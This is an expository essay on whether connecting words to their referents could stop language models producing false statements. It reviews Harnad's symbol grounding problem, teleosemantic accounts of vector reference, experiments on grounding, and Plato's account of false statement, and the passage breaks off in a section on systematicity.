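# Whether grounding individual symbols can prevent false outputs in language models

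## What is it to ground a symbol, and what makes an output false?

Symbol grounding is the connection between a symbol, such as a word, and the thing in the world it stands for. The term comes from cognitive science and is now used in debates about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models sometimes produce false statements in the same confident tone as true ones. Some writers attribute this to missing grounding. They argue that a program that has processed only text has nothing to connect its words to the world, so its statements depart from the facts. On that view, connecting each word to its referent should greatly reduce the number of false statements.

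A small case gives reason to doubt that grounding symbols can prevent false outputs. In May 2025, for *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Each answer was a proper date in the requested format, and nothing in them suggests that the model had trouble with the words. When the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different wrong titles, all plausible for someone in his field, machine learning. The name had apparently led each system to roughly the right man. Even if a model's use of the name picks out exactly Kalai, and "born in March" has its ordinary meaning in the model's output, the model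 can still falsely write that Kalai was born in March.

Whether this case is typical, and whether a better kind of grounding would prevent it, depends on what grounding is and what sort of thing can be false.

### Harnad's problem and his remedy

The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the problem and gave it its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which addressed an older kind of AI. Many researchers then thought the mind was a symbol system, meaning a set of tokens with arbitrary shapes, explicit rules for combining and recombining them by shape alone, and a systematic way of interpreting the resulting strings as descriptions of something. Harnad objected that only people outside the system do the interpreting, so the meaning of its symbols is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", like the meaning of the print in a book.

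Harnad illustrates this with a person who must learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each entry explains unknown characters with other unknown characters. He calls the task difficult for someone who already speaks a language. Codebreakers and students of lost scripts manage something similar, but they start with a first language and knowledge of the world. He thinks the task is impossible for a learner with no language at all, which is the position of a purely symbolic program. A footnote adds that a bigger library would not help such a learner, even if it held all of Chinese literature, including computer programs. Developers now train language models on similar material.

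A complete dictionary, one that defines every word it uses, must contain circular definitions. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues, 2014) treats a dictionary as a graph with an arrow from every defining word to the word it defines. In a complete dictionary, every word has at least one arrow coming in, so tracing the arrows backwards never reaches a starting point. Because the number of words is finite, the trail must eventually enter a loop. A reader who knows none of the words in a loop cannot learn any of them from definitions.

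Harnad proposes grounding symbols in the senses. He starts from two human abilities, discrimination and identification. With horses, discrimination means telling two of them apart and judging how alike they are, while identification means calling each one a horse and not a mule. He explains discrimination by *iconic representations*, which are internal analogues of the patterns that objects project onto the sense organs. Icons don't work for identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. Identification needs *categorical representations*, which are icons reduced to the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things they might be confused with. People learn most of these features from experience, and Harnad suggests neural networks as a possible learning mechanism. An arbitrary name becomes a grounded elementary symbol when it is attached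 to a detector for these features.

Other symbols can then be grounded by defining them with symbols that already are. If "horse" and "stripes" each have a detector, "zebra" needs only the definition "horse & stripes", and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognize one at first sight. Few words need to be grounded directly. A set of known words is enough to define all the others if it contains at least one word from every loop of definitions, and Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues put the smallest such set at about 1% of a dictionary. That figure is rough because they left out grammatical words and counted only the first sense of each word. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings, Harnad gives a figure of around 1,000 words.

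Harnad did not offer this as an account of error. He says in another footnote that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind, not for AI in general. If an automated dictionary does its job, nobody has reason to demand that its symbols mean anything to it. He did allow that grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. A system whose detectors reliably produce "horse" in the presence of horses has, in his words, "an inert taxonomy". It has not stated that this is a horse, because it has nothing that functions as "this", "a", or the "is" that applies a description to a thing. It can make statements only once it combines names into propositions. And the definition of "zebra", however well grounded, lets a system recognise zebras but does not tell it whether there is one behind the barn.

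### Words refer, statements are true or false

*Reference* is the relation between a representation and the object or property it stands for. The name "Barack Obama", for example, refers to a particular man. The entry *Reference* (2003) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the metaphor of words "hooking onto" things, and notes that some names, such as "Santa Claus", may only purport to refer. Other words, such as "if", do not even purport to refer. Harnad (2024) remarks in *Language Writ Large*, a written dialogue with the model GPT-4, that one cannot point to an "if" as one can to a cat.

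A name by itself is neither true nor false. Aristotle already held that truth and falsity require the combination or separation of names and verbs, as the encyclopedia's entry *Propositions* recounts. Harnad put the same point to GPT-4 as a correction: "cat" has a referent, while "the cat is on the mat" has a subject, a predicate and a truth value. The exclamation "Cat!" has no truth value. "That is a cat" has one. (Usage varies here. The logician Gottlob Frege held that whole sentences refer too, and that what they refer to is their truth value.)

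A *proposition* is what a statement says. An English speaker who says "Snow is white" and a German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. According to the entry *Structured Propositions* (1997), propositions are primarily what is true or false, and a sentence is true or false because of the proposition it expresses. On the view the entry describes, propositions have parts. "Jason loves Patty" expresses a proposition made up of Jason, the relation of loving, and Patty, together with something that joins the three into a unity, since a bare list of them makes no claim.

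A rival view identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds, or ways things could have been, in which it is true. Philosophers have found this too coarse, since it makes all mathematical truths the same proposition, but it helps explain two further terms. The *truth condition* of a statement is how the world would have to be for the statement to be true. We can write it as a function *f* that assigns "true" or "false" to each possible world *w*. The *truth value* is the function's output for the actual world. For "Kalai was born in March", *f*(*w*) is true in every world where he was born in March and false in all others. A person can understand this function perfectly without knowing which world is actual, as when they understand a question but don't know the answer.

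A statement's truth value also does not depend on how the statement was produced. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, compares two sources for the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". One is a calibrated laboratory test, with logs and reference standards that can expose a mistake. The other is a model working from text alone, which produces the sentence because such numbers are typical of that kind of document. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases, and the model's version may be true, but only the laboratory test has checks that could have stopped a false result. Reynolds concludes that a system can have content without being able to detect and repair new errors.

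### How a language model writes a sentence

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. It converts each token into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers also called a vector. A stack of layers then adjusts each token's vector based on the other tokens, so that "bank" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. From the final vectors, the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In *pre-training*, developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of human writing, and adjust its internal settings to make the token that actually followed more probable. As a result, words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Because pre-training measures success by how well the model predicts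 text, truth matters only to the extent that it affected what people wrote. In *post-training*, developers adjust the model further towards answers that are helpful, harmless and accurate.

The dictionary problem also arises for language models, with vectors in place of characters. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that these vectors can be grounded, even though a model seems stuck on "a carousel of numbers". In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) hold that such models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. This dispute needs separate discussion, and it is hard even to state while "grounding" has several meanings.

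### Five things called grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding. *Referential grounding* connects a representation, such as the word "Paris" or a map of Paris, to a thing in the world, in this case the city. *Sensorimotor grounding* connects a word to representations of sensing and moving within the same system, as when "football" is connected to the feel of kicking and the look of a pitch. *Relational grounding* connects words to other words; learning that bachelors are unmarried males connects "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male". *Communicative grounding* is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing, for example when one asks the other to repeat a garbled sentence. *Epistemic grounding* connects language to a store of information. Their example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that suggested diagnoses of blood infections by searching a base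 of medical facts and rules.

When AI companies advertise "grounded" answers, they nearly always mean this in the epistemic sense, meaning that the system looks up documents and ties its answer to them. This usage causes much confusion. A company can truthfully report that grounding reduced errors in its product, but that has no bearing on whether the model's words refer to anything, and a philosophical proof that they do would give a customer no reason to trust the answers.

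Of the five, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider only referential grounding relevant to Harnad's problem, because the other four all tie representations to further representations. A knowledge base, for example, consists of symbols, which need connecting to the world as much as the model's own words do. They class Harnad's remedy as sensorimotor grounding and apply the same reasoning to it. Linking "horse" to an inner image of a horse leaves open what makes the image an image of horses. In his blog post, Harnad agrees that grounding is about referents, but insists that a word is connected to its referent by the capacity to recognise and handle the thing itself. He says a robot might have that capacity, but a program confined to words cannot. Despite this disagreement, both sides understand grounding as a relation between a representation and a thing, which is enough to begin on the question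 of false outputs. Neither account, as described so far, includes checking whether a statement is true.

### False outputs and their neighbours

A false output is a statement that a model presents as fact but that does not match the world. A model that writes a short story in which Kalai is born in March has not made a mistake, because it does not present the story as fact. An admission of ignorance is not a false output either. False outputs are usually called "hallucinations". *Language Without Propositions* (2026), an article from the aesthetics department of Masaryk University, finds this term misleading because a human hallucination is a false impression, while a model's is a false statement. The complaint is fair, since the word suggests an error in perception when the error is in the proposition.

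An output can be bad without being false. Kalai and colleagues include the greeting "Greatings. How kan eye help?" among the errors in their formal analysis, though nothing in it is untrue. A string such as "Kalai was born between heavier and Tuesday" cannot be false either, because it has no truth condition. This is somewhat awkward for the view that missing grounding explains falsehood. If a model had no grounding at all, its sentences would have no meaning of their own. They would be false only as readers interpret them, just as a random arrangement of pebbles might happen to spell out a falsehood. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the matching point that an internal state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. Anyone who calls a model's statements false in their own right has therefore already granted them some grounding. The issue does not affect how errors are counted,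 because one can take the proposition a competent reader would find in the output and compare it with the world.

An output can also depart from a text that the user has supplied. Researchers often call this an *intrinsic* hallucination and reserve *extrinsic* for outputs that contradict the training data or outside reality. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the intrinsic kind by asking how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question and contains one D. Those answers conflict with the prompt and are also false, but an output can have one fault without the other. If a user supplies an old encyclopedia article that lists Pluto as the ninth planet, a faithful summary will repeat that false claim, while one that corrects it will be true but unfaithful to the article.

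The distinction matters for reading the research because a common alternative definition counts any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues observe that if the training data contain only truths, every factual error is also a hallucination in this sense, because true statements cannot support a false one. But a hallucination in this sense can still be true. For example, a model that correctly adds two numbers nobody has added before may produce a true statement that appears in no document.

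## Can the vectors inside a language model refer to things in the world?

A language model adds and multiplies lists of numbers, called vectors. The *vector grounding problem* is the question of how these vectors could refer to people, cities and months without taking all their meaning from the people who read the output. Coelho Mollo and Millière named the problem and modelled it on Harnad's symbol grounding problem. If the vectors behind "Kalai" and "March" refer to nothing, then grounding is missing and might explain the false birthday. If the vectors do refer, the false birthday needs another explanation.

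### The octopus test

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about this problem. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it uses statistics to learn which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering both castaways. When it writes about coconuts, its messages may read perfectly well, yet it seems wrong to say that it has told anyone anything about them, because nothing connects its signals to coconuts. A language model appears to be in the same position.

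Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually give itself away, for instance when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop that part of the story and assume that the castaways might never notice the switch, because current models often give plausible answers to such questions. In this version, if the octopus lacks meaning, its messages do not show it.

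### Two conditions for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model can do better than the octopus seems to. They first posted their argument in April 2023 and published the final version in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026. The argument starts from *teleosemantics*, a family of theories about how brain states come to be about things. On these theories, a state refers to something if it meets two conditions.

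To represent something, a part of a system must carry information about it. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Likewise, certain cells in the visual cortex carry information about edges because edges in front of the eyes activate them. The system must also use the information. Every effect carries some information about its cause, so without this second requirement almost everything would represent something.

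The other condition concerns history. The function of a heart is to pump blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, which is why hearts still exist. Evolution likewise kept the edge cells because they responded to edges, which gave them the function of signalling edges. A function sets a standard of success, so an edge cell that fires when there is no edge has failed at its function. Edge cells can therefore misrepresent as well as represent.

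A language model's informational link to the world runs through people. People see and handle things and then write about them, so their text carries information about the world. Even word order can carry it, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered", which lists three events in the order they happened. A model trained on such text has an indirect link to what the text describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that humans rely on indirect links too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still refer to it because others passed the word on to them. A language model is one more link in this chain of testimony. In a 2026 summary of the paper, they concede that there is a substantial difference, because a language model depends on people for all its links to the world and a human does not.

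The historical condition is harder to meet, because success in pre-training depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore distinguish the immediate function of predicting tokens from an ultimate function that this might serve, such as describing the world accurately. They offer two arguments that training can give a model's internal states an ultimate function of this kind.

### The argument from post-training

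Their main argument uses a simplified example. Judges compare pairs of responses from a pre-trained model that can follow instructions, and mark the more truthful one, ignoring style and everything else. Training then makes the preferred responses more probable and the others less so. This strengthens the internal states that helped to produce the truthful responses, and those states helped because they carried information about the facts. These states now have the function of carrying that information, and whether they succeed depends on how the world is.

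In this example, the judges rank whole responses. They might prefer "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin", but they don't mark the word "Paris" as correct by itself. If the argument works, the states behind individual words refer to things because they help to make true statements. In Harnad's account, by contrast, a system grounds its words before combining them into statements.

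Coelho Mollo and Millière, who defend grounding in language models, say that a model that occasionally hallucinates can still have states that refer, provided that training selected those states for carrying information about the world. On their account, then, a grounded model can still say false things.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that, since pre-training makes language models so impressive, post-training is too marginal to determine whether they mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system is impressive and whether its states refer are separate questions. A simple animal can have states that refer without doing anything impressive, and an impressive system might have no such states.

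They use another thought experiment to separate the question of whether a model's states refer from the question of whether its outputs are accurate. Someone sets the parameters of an untrained model at random, and by coincidence they match those of a trained model. On their account, the copy's states refer to nothing because the copy has no history. Yet the two models would compute the same probabilities for every prompt, so they would be equally likely to give Kalai the wrong birthday. Reference itself therefore has no effect, on this account, on what a model writes. Training for factual accuracy may both establish reference and reduce errors, but the reduction comes from the new parameter values, which the copy also has.

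### The argument from pre-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about whether pre-training alone could be enough. They reason that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. To predict text, a model could memorise huge numbers of sentences, or keep track of the situation behind them and work out which words are likely. Keeping track takes far fewer parameters when many sentences describe the same situation, so training on prediction should sometimes favour internal states that track the world.

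Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of Othello games. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. The researchers found that its internal activations encoded the position, with each square marked as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. To test whether the model used this encoding, they changed a square in it from "yours" to "mine". The model's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the encoding has the function of tracking the position.

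They limit this argument to narrow domains such as games, which have fixed pieces and exact rules. In Othello, the list of moves also completely determines the position, so a model that reads the list has all the evidence it needs. Most facts are not like this. For example, a model cannot work out when Kalai was born from reading about machine learning, however much it reads.

### Images and robot bodies

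Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, whereas Harnad's remedy suggests that a camera or a robot body would enable a model to refer to things in the world. Images and bodies are unnecessary if a model trained only on text can meet both conditions. To show that they are insufficient, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Its training rewarded only correct matches between two representations, so it is doubtful whether any of its states acquired the function of tracking things in the world.

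The same doubt applies to a proposal by the computer scientist Anders Søgaard. According to *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023), Søgaard suggests making progress on grounding by matching a language model's word vectors with the vectors that a vision model computes for objects. There is evidence that the two sets of vectors can have the same geometry, which would make the matching possible. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's reasoning, matching them would still only connect vectors with other vectors.

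Connecting a language model to a robot does not automatically make the model's internal states refer to things in the world. In the SayCan robot system, a language model broke spoken instructions into steps for a robot to carry out. The developers did not train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so on this account the robot's contact with the world added nothing to what the model's states referred to. In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of the robot's own movements. That training preserves some internal states because they help the robot act successfully, and this can give those states a function that involves the world.

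### An experiment with two kinds of token

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when a model begins to connect words with a scene. They used CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with young children, with notes on what was happening. They gave every word two separate tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. The two tokens for "book" were as different to the model as any two words, so it could learn only from the data that they belonged together. The researchers trained small models from scratch on this data, using ordinary next-token prediction.

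They then tested 100 common nouns, with ten short contexts for each. In one context, the scene describes a child who asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". They measured how strongly the model expected the child's next word to be "book". For comparison, they replaced "book" in the scene with each of the other 99 nouns, such as "toy", and again measured how strongly the model expected the child to say "book".

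Their measure was *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word. The more the model expects a word, the lower its surprisal. For each noun, they subtracted the surprisal in the matching scene from the average surprisal in the mismatched ones:

gain = average surprisal (mismatched scene) − surprisal (matching scene)

A positive gain means that the matching scene helped. In transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, surprisal kept falling during training in matching scenes but soon levelled off at a high value in mismatched ones. An older type of network, the LSTM, showed hardly any gap. The researchers also checked whether the transformers were only learning how often the two tokens for a word occurred near each other. Early in training, these counts explained more and more of the variation in gain between words. Later they explained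 less, even though the gain kept growing.

The researchers also identified the parts of the network that did the work. An *attention head* is a component that carries information from one position in a text to another. In a 12-layer model, they picked out the heads that mainly carried information from the object in the scene to the position just before the spoken word. By the end of training there were on average about seven of these heads per context, mostly in the middle layers. Switching them off raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, the typical probability of the right word fell from about 0.8% to just under 0.4%. (Both figures are low, but a great many words can follow "I love this".)

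A second version used photographs instead of written scenes. A vision model trained only on images turned each photograph into vectors. For the mismatched scenes, the researchers used an image generator to repaint the part of the photograph that showed the object. The gap was smaller but still clear. Switching off the relevant heads, as identified by one method, raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11.

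These results show that training on prediction alone can produce a mechanism that uses a scene to choose a word. The researchers intervened on the heads, so the evidence is stronger than a correlation. But in the main experiment the "scene" consists of words that a transcriber typed. Wu and colleagues call it a proxy, and accept that the experiment can also be read as a study of how models connect symbols with each other. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, that would be relational grounding, and the version with photographs would be sensorimotor grounding. Neither version shows what makes the scene tokens themselves refer to books. The test also doesn't measure whether a model's statements are true, because a model does well if it predicts "book" when there is a book in the scene, even if it would then say something false about the book.

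### Does the system need its own contact with the world?

Harnad thinks Coelho Mollo and Millière miss the point. He agrees that people learn many words indirectly, from descriptions of what others have experienced. But a description is only useful to someone who already understands its words, and Harnad thinks this requires grounding enough of them in one's own experience. On this view, uranium is a misleading example. Someone who has never seen uranium can learn that it is a heavy metal because she has lifted heavy things and touched metal. A model trained on text has no such experience, so more descriptions only link ungrounded words to other ungrounded words.

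Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that the problem is whether a model's states have meaning of their own, which is separate from how they acquired it. States that depend on other people for their meaning can still refer to things. The two sides largely agree about how language models work, but disagree about whether each system that uses words must have its own direct contact with the world. Even if Harnad is right that it must, such contact would not guarantee true statements, since a colleague who sees Kalai every day can still be wrong about his birthday.

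*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) raises a similar objection, starting with animals. A cat hunting a mouse follows its position and speed precisely without words. A child has this kind of contact with cats before she learns the word "cat", which then becomes linked to it. Cojocariu finds teleosemantics convincing for cases like the frog, whose detectors evolved because frogs that failed to detect flies went hungry. Language models have no such stake in the world. Their training selects for text that human raters approve of, so Cojocariu thinks their connection to the world comes from the raters.

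The objection has some merit, because raters who do not know the facts may reward a fluent falsehood, and training will then strengthen whatever produced it. But it applies less to robots whose training depends on whether their actions work. Cojocariu also argues that no test carried out in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. Counting a system's false statements is such a test. If he is right, a grounded system and a merely fluent one could make the same number of errors, which would undercut any attempt to explain false outputs by missing grounding.

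Other critics deny that any causal relation could amount to reference. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, Wolfgang Stegemann compares language models to a thermometer, which correlates with temperature but does not understand it. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some of a model's states refer, which in their view requires neither understanding nor a mind. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, asks how such a model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which engineers also tune until it works. The controller's states may also refer, in a minimal way. But if reference is that easy to achieve, it is unlikely to prevent many false statements.

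### The view that the outputs are meaningless

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach a more radical conclusion. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have these intentions.

For the first premise, Hattangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She believes the animal is stuck there, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to mean that. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat her sentence was about. They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could mean different things in different possible languages, so the speaker must somehow settle on one set of conventions.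 Sita doesn't have to do this consciously, as long as her thought about the animal leads her to say the words.

They support the second premise by describing how language models process text. Models split text into tokens based on how often strings occur, regardless of meaning. The same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, so they doubt that a model's vectors carry the information that they represent language. They also say that "bat" receives the same vector in both of its senses, but this is true only when the word enters the network. In later layers, the two senses have different vectors, as with "bank". This weakens one reason for thinking that a language model has nothing similar to intentions, though it does not show that the model has them.

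The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen deny that speakers need such specific intentions. In their example, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false, since Gödel proved it, but she is still talking about Peano because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think that language models pick up names in the same way. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and so is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen admit they cannot prove that models have this minimal intention, but they see no clear argument that models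 lack it.

If a language model's outputs are meaningless, it may seem puzzling that people learn so much from them. To explain this, Hattangadi and Schoubye compare the outputs to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. Someone who sees the trail will automatically read it as if an English speaker had written it, even if she knows an ant made it. They call what she reads into it "ersatz meaning", and they think users read the outputs in the same way.

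On this view, a model's outputs are false only as readers interpret them. Hattangadi and Schoubye accept this when they describe hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation". But if every output lacks meaning, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" would be as meaningless as "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" when a model produces it, so missing meaning cannot by itself explain why some outputs are false and others true.

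### Two routes to a proposition

Floridi and colleagues offer the fullest argument that false outputs do follow from missing grounding. They compare two ways in which a person with a question can arrive at a proposition. Their example is Alice, who wants to know what plants need for photosynthesis. Her situation, *h*, includes her question and what she already knows. On the human route, she consults what people have written and interprets it:

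situation → human-written content → propositions

On the artificial route, she asks a language model and interprets its answer:

situation → prompt → trained model with the prompt → output text → propositions

Each arrow is a *relation*, which can lead from one starting point to several results. (A *function* would allow only one.) Relations suit this purpose because Alice can word her question in different ways, the model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a reader can understand an answer in more than one way. Following all the arrows from *h* gives two sets of propositions. *Human*(*h*) contains what an idealised person could learn from reliable content, and *AI*(*h*) contains what a reader would take from the model's output. Floridi and colleagues count the output as sound if everything in the second set is also in the first:

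*AI*(*h*) ⊆ *Human*(*h*)

A hallucination is any proposition that is in *AI*(*h*) but not in *Human*(*h*). In Alice's case, *Human*(*h*) lists light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound, while "light, carbon dioxide and soil" contains a hallucination because soil is not on the list. If the model declines to answer, *AI*(*h*) is empty, and a refusal always counts as sound because the empty set is a subset of every set. When a prompt is ambiguous, so that people with different questions would type the same words, an answer is sound for all of them only if everything in it belongs to each person's *Human*(*h*).

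Under this definition, a correct answer can count as a failure. Floridi and colleagues discuss a customer-service chatbot from the payments company Klarna that answered a programming question correctly. They count the answer as a failure because nothing in the company's customer-service material supported it. A false answer can also pass if the content that people rely on contains the same error.

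Grounding enters the argument through one more arrow, which stands for experience and leads directly from the human situation to the world. The artificial route has no such arrow. People connect words to things by perceiving and acting on those things, and by having to justify their claims to each other. Their texts are therefore already grounded when a model is trained on them. The model learns patterns in these texts, for example that "Paris" often occurs near "capital" and "France". In Floridi and colleagues' view, it learns from this that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that Paris is the capital. At the end of the route, the reader, not the model, turns the output into a proposition. Floridi and colleagues therefore say that language models circumvent the grounding problem, because the models use connections that people have established without establishing any themselves.

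Floridi and colleagues argue that false outputs are inevitable because a system without grounding cannot distinguish a plausible sequence of words from a true one. "Paris" and "Berlin" are both just tokens to it, and it cannot independently check which city has the Eiffel Tower. Its answers are good only when the patterns in the text match the facts. They regard the resulting falsehoods as a structural feature that developers can manage but not eliminate.

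They apply the same reasoning to the evidence for grounding. If some of a model's states track things in the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière believe, they argue that the tracking depends on the grounding people put into the text. They argue that the written scenes and photographs in Wu and colleagues' experiment are both representations made by people, so the model only learned to connect one set of representations with another. They say much the same about robots and systems that look up documents. Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer to Harnad also applies here, because a model's states could still refer to things even if their reference depends on people.

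The inference from missing grounding to false outputs is weaker than it looks because, as Floridi and colleagues acknowledge, the definition of a hallucination does not use the arrow for experience. *Human*(*h*) contains what Alice could learn by reading, so she does not need to have observed a leaf taking in carbon dioxide. Both routes go through text, and the human route gives good answers because the definition assumes an idealised reader and reliable content. A careless reader could still answer "soil" despite a lifetime of experience with plants.

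Floridi and colleagues also list where the artificial route can go wrong, and several of these problems have little to do with whether words refer. The training data may be biased or the prompt unclear. A model may also have learned the right fact and still produce the wrong token because it picks tokens partly at random, and grounding its words would not prevent that.

Their point about checking is more persuasive. A model that works only from text cannot go and look at the Eiffel Tower, so it lacks a way to find out whether a statement about the tower is true. But a speaker can lack this even when all her words refer. She may know exactly which tower and which city she is talking about and still need a map to find out that the tower is not in Berlin.

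## How can correctly grounded words still form a false statement?

People who blame false outputs on missing grounding may be making any of three claims. They may mean that missing grounding causes the false outputs language models now produce. They may mean that grounding is necessary, so no ungrounded system could avoid false outputs. Or they may mean that grounding is sufficient, so a system whose words were all grounded would produce none.

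Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a walker gets lost because she left her map at home. A map still wasn't necessary, since signposts would also have got her to the village, and it might not have been sufficient, since people with maps also get lost.

Floridi and colleagues defend the causal claim for language models. The necessity claim is harder to defend. A machine that only repeated sentences from a carefully checked almanac would produce no falsehoods, even if its words had no meaning beyond what readers gave them. The sufficiency claim matters most to anyone who hopes to end hallucinations by connecting each word to its referent, because that plan depends on it. Harnad never made this claim, and few people would state it so baldly.

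### The recombination argument

In one paragraph of *Language Without Propositions*, Jakub Mácha argues that even if every symbol and vector in a language model were grounded, the model could still combine these terms into an output that expresses a false proposition. He acknowledges that grounding every word is difficult because many words do not refer to anything, and on a strict view only proper names do. He sets this difficulty aside by assuming that grounding a non-referring word means giving it an accurate meaning.

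With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every word in the system has its correct referent or meaning.
2. The system can combine these words into sentences it has never met, and the words keep their meanings there.
3. Truth and falsity belong to the proposition that a whole sentence expresses, and they depend on how the world is as well as on what the words mean.
4. Some of the sentences that the system can build express propositions that do not match the world.
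5. Therefore, a system whose words all have their correct referents or meanings can produce a false sentence.

The argument shows only that grounding words one at a time leaves something out, so correctly grounded words can still form a false statement. It does not show that such falsehoods would be common or that grounding is useless. Mácha sometimes goes further, as when he calls the attempt to supply models with reference "futile". But a few lines later he concedes "a grain of truth" in the grounding problem, because he thinks that whole propositions need grounding.

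In a note to the same passage, Mácha writes that a speaker justifies a claim by relating it to other propositions she believes, which serve as her evidence or reasons. (He holds that current models cannot do this because they do not represent propositions.) Perception or causal contact may connect the word "nurse" to nurses, but that connection is not evidence that any particular person is a nurse.

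### Theaetetus sits, Theaetetus flies

The core of this argument is in Plato's *Sophist*, a dialogue about what a sophist is. The speakers want to say that sophists deal in falsehoods, but the philosopher Parmenides had taught that nobody can speak or think of what is not. A false statement seems to speak of what is not, so it seems to be about nothing, and it is then hard to see how it could be a statement.

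In Plato's *Sophist*, a visitor from Elea answers with two sentences about the young man he is talking to, "Theaetetus sits" and "Theaetetus, with whom I am now talking, flies". Theaetetus agrees that both are about him, and that the first is true and the second false. Both words in the false sentence are well grounded, since "Theaetetus" names someone taking part in the conversation and "flies" stands for something that birds really do. The sentence is false because of how it combines them.

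The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Method and Metaphysics in Plato's Sophist and Statesman* explains that, in Plato's solution, the name picks out something to talk about and the verb ascribes an action to it. The statement is true if the subject is performing that action, and false if the action is different from what the subject is doing. Plato's visitor adds that a sentence with no subject would not be a sentence. For Plato, then, a speaker has to succeed in referring to Theaetetus before she can say anything false about him.

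Scholars disagree about what "different" means here. Flying is different from being snub-nosed, but a snub-nosed man could still fly. On one reading, flying must differ from everything that Theaetetus is, which would mean going through all his properties. The encyclopedia's entry favours a reading that needs only one property from the relevant range. Theaetetus is sitting, sitting is a kind of rest, and a man at rest isn't flying. On either reading, a person finds out that the sentence is false by looking at Theaetetus, because the meanings of "Theaetetus" and "flies" don't determine whether it is true. Plato extends the account to thought, which he describes as the soul's silent conversation with itself, so an unspoken thought can be false in the same way.

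### Why a speaker who can say one thing can say another

The recombination argument assumes that a system can rearrange its words without changing their meanings. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the classic defence of this assumption for human beings in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), where they argued that the mind could not be a neural network of the kind then in fashion. Their main evidence was what they called *systematicity*, meaning that the ability to produce and understand some sentences comes with the ability to produce and understand certain others.

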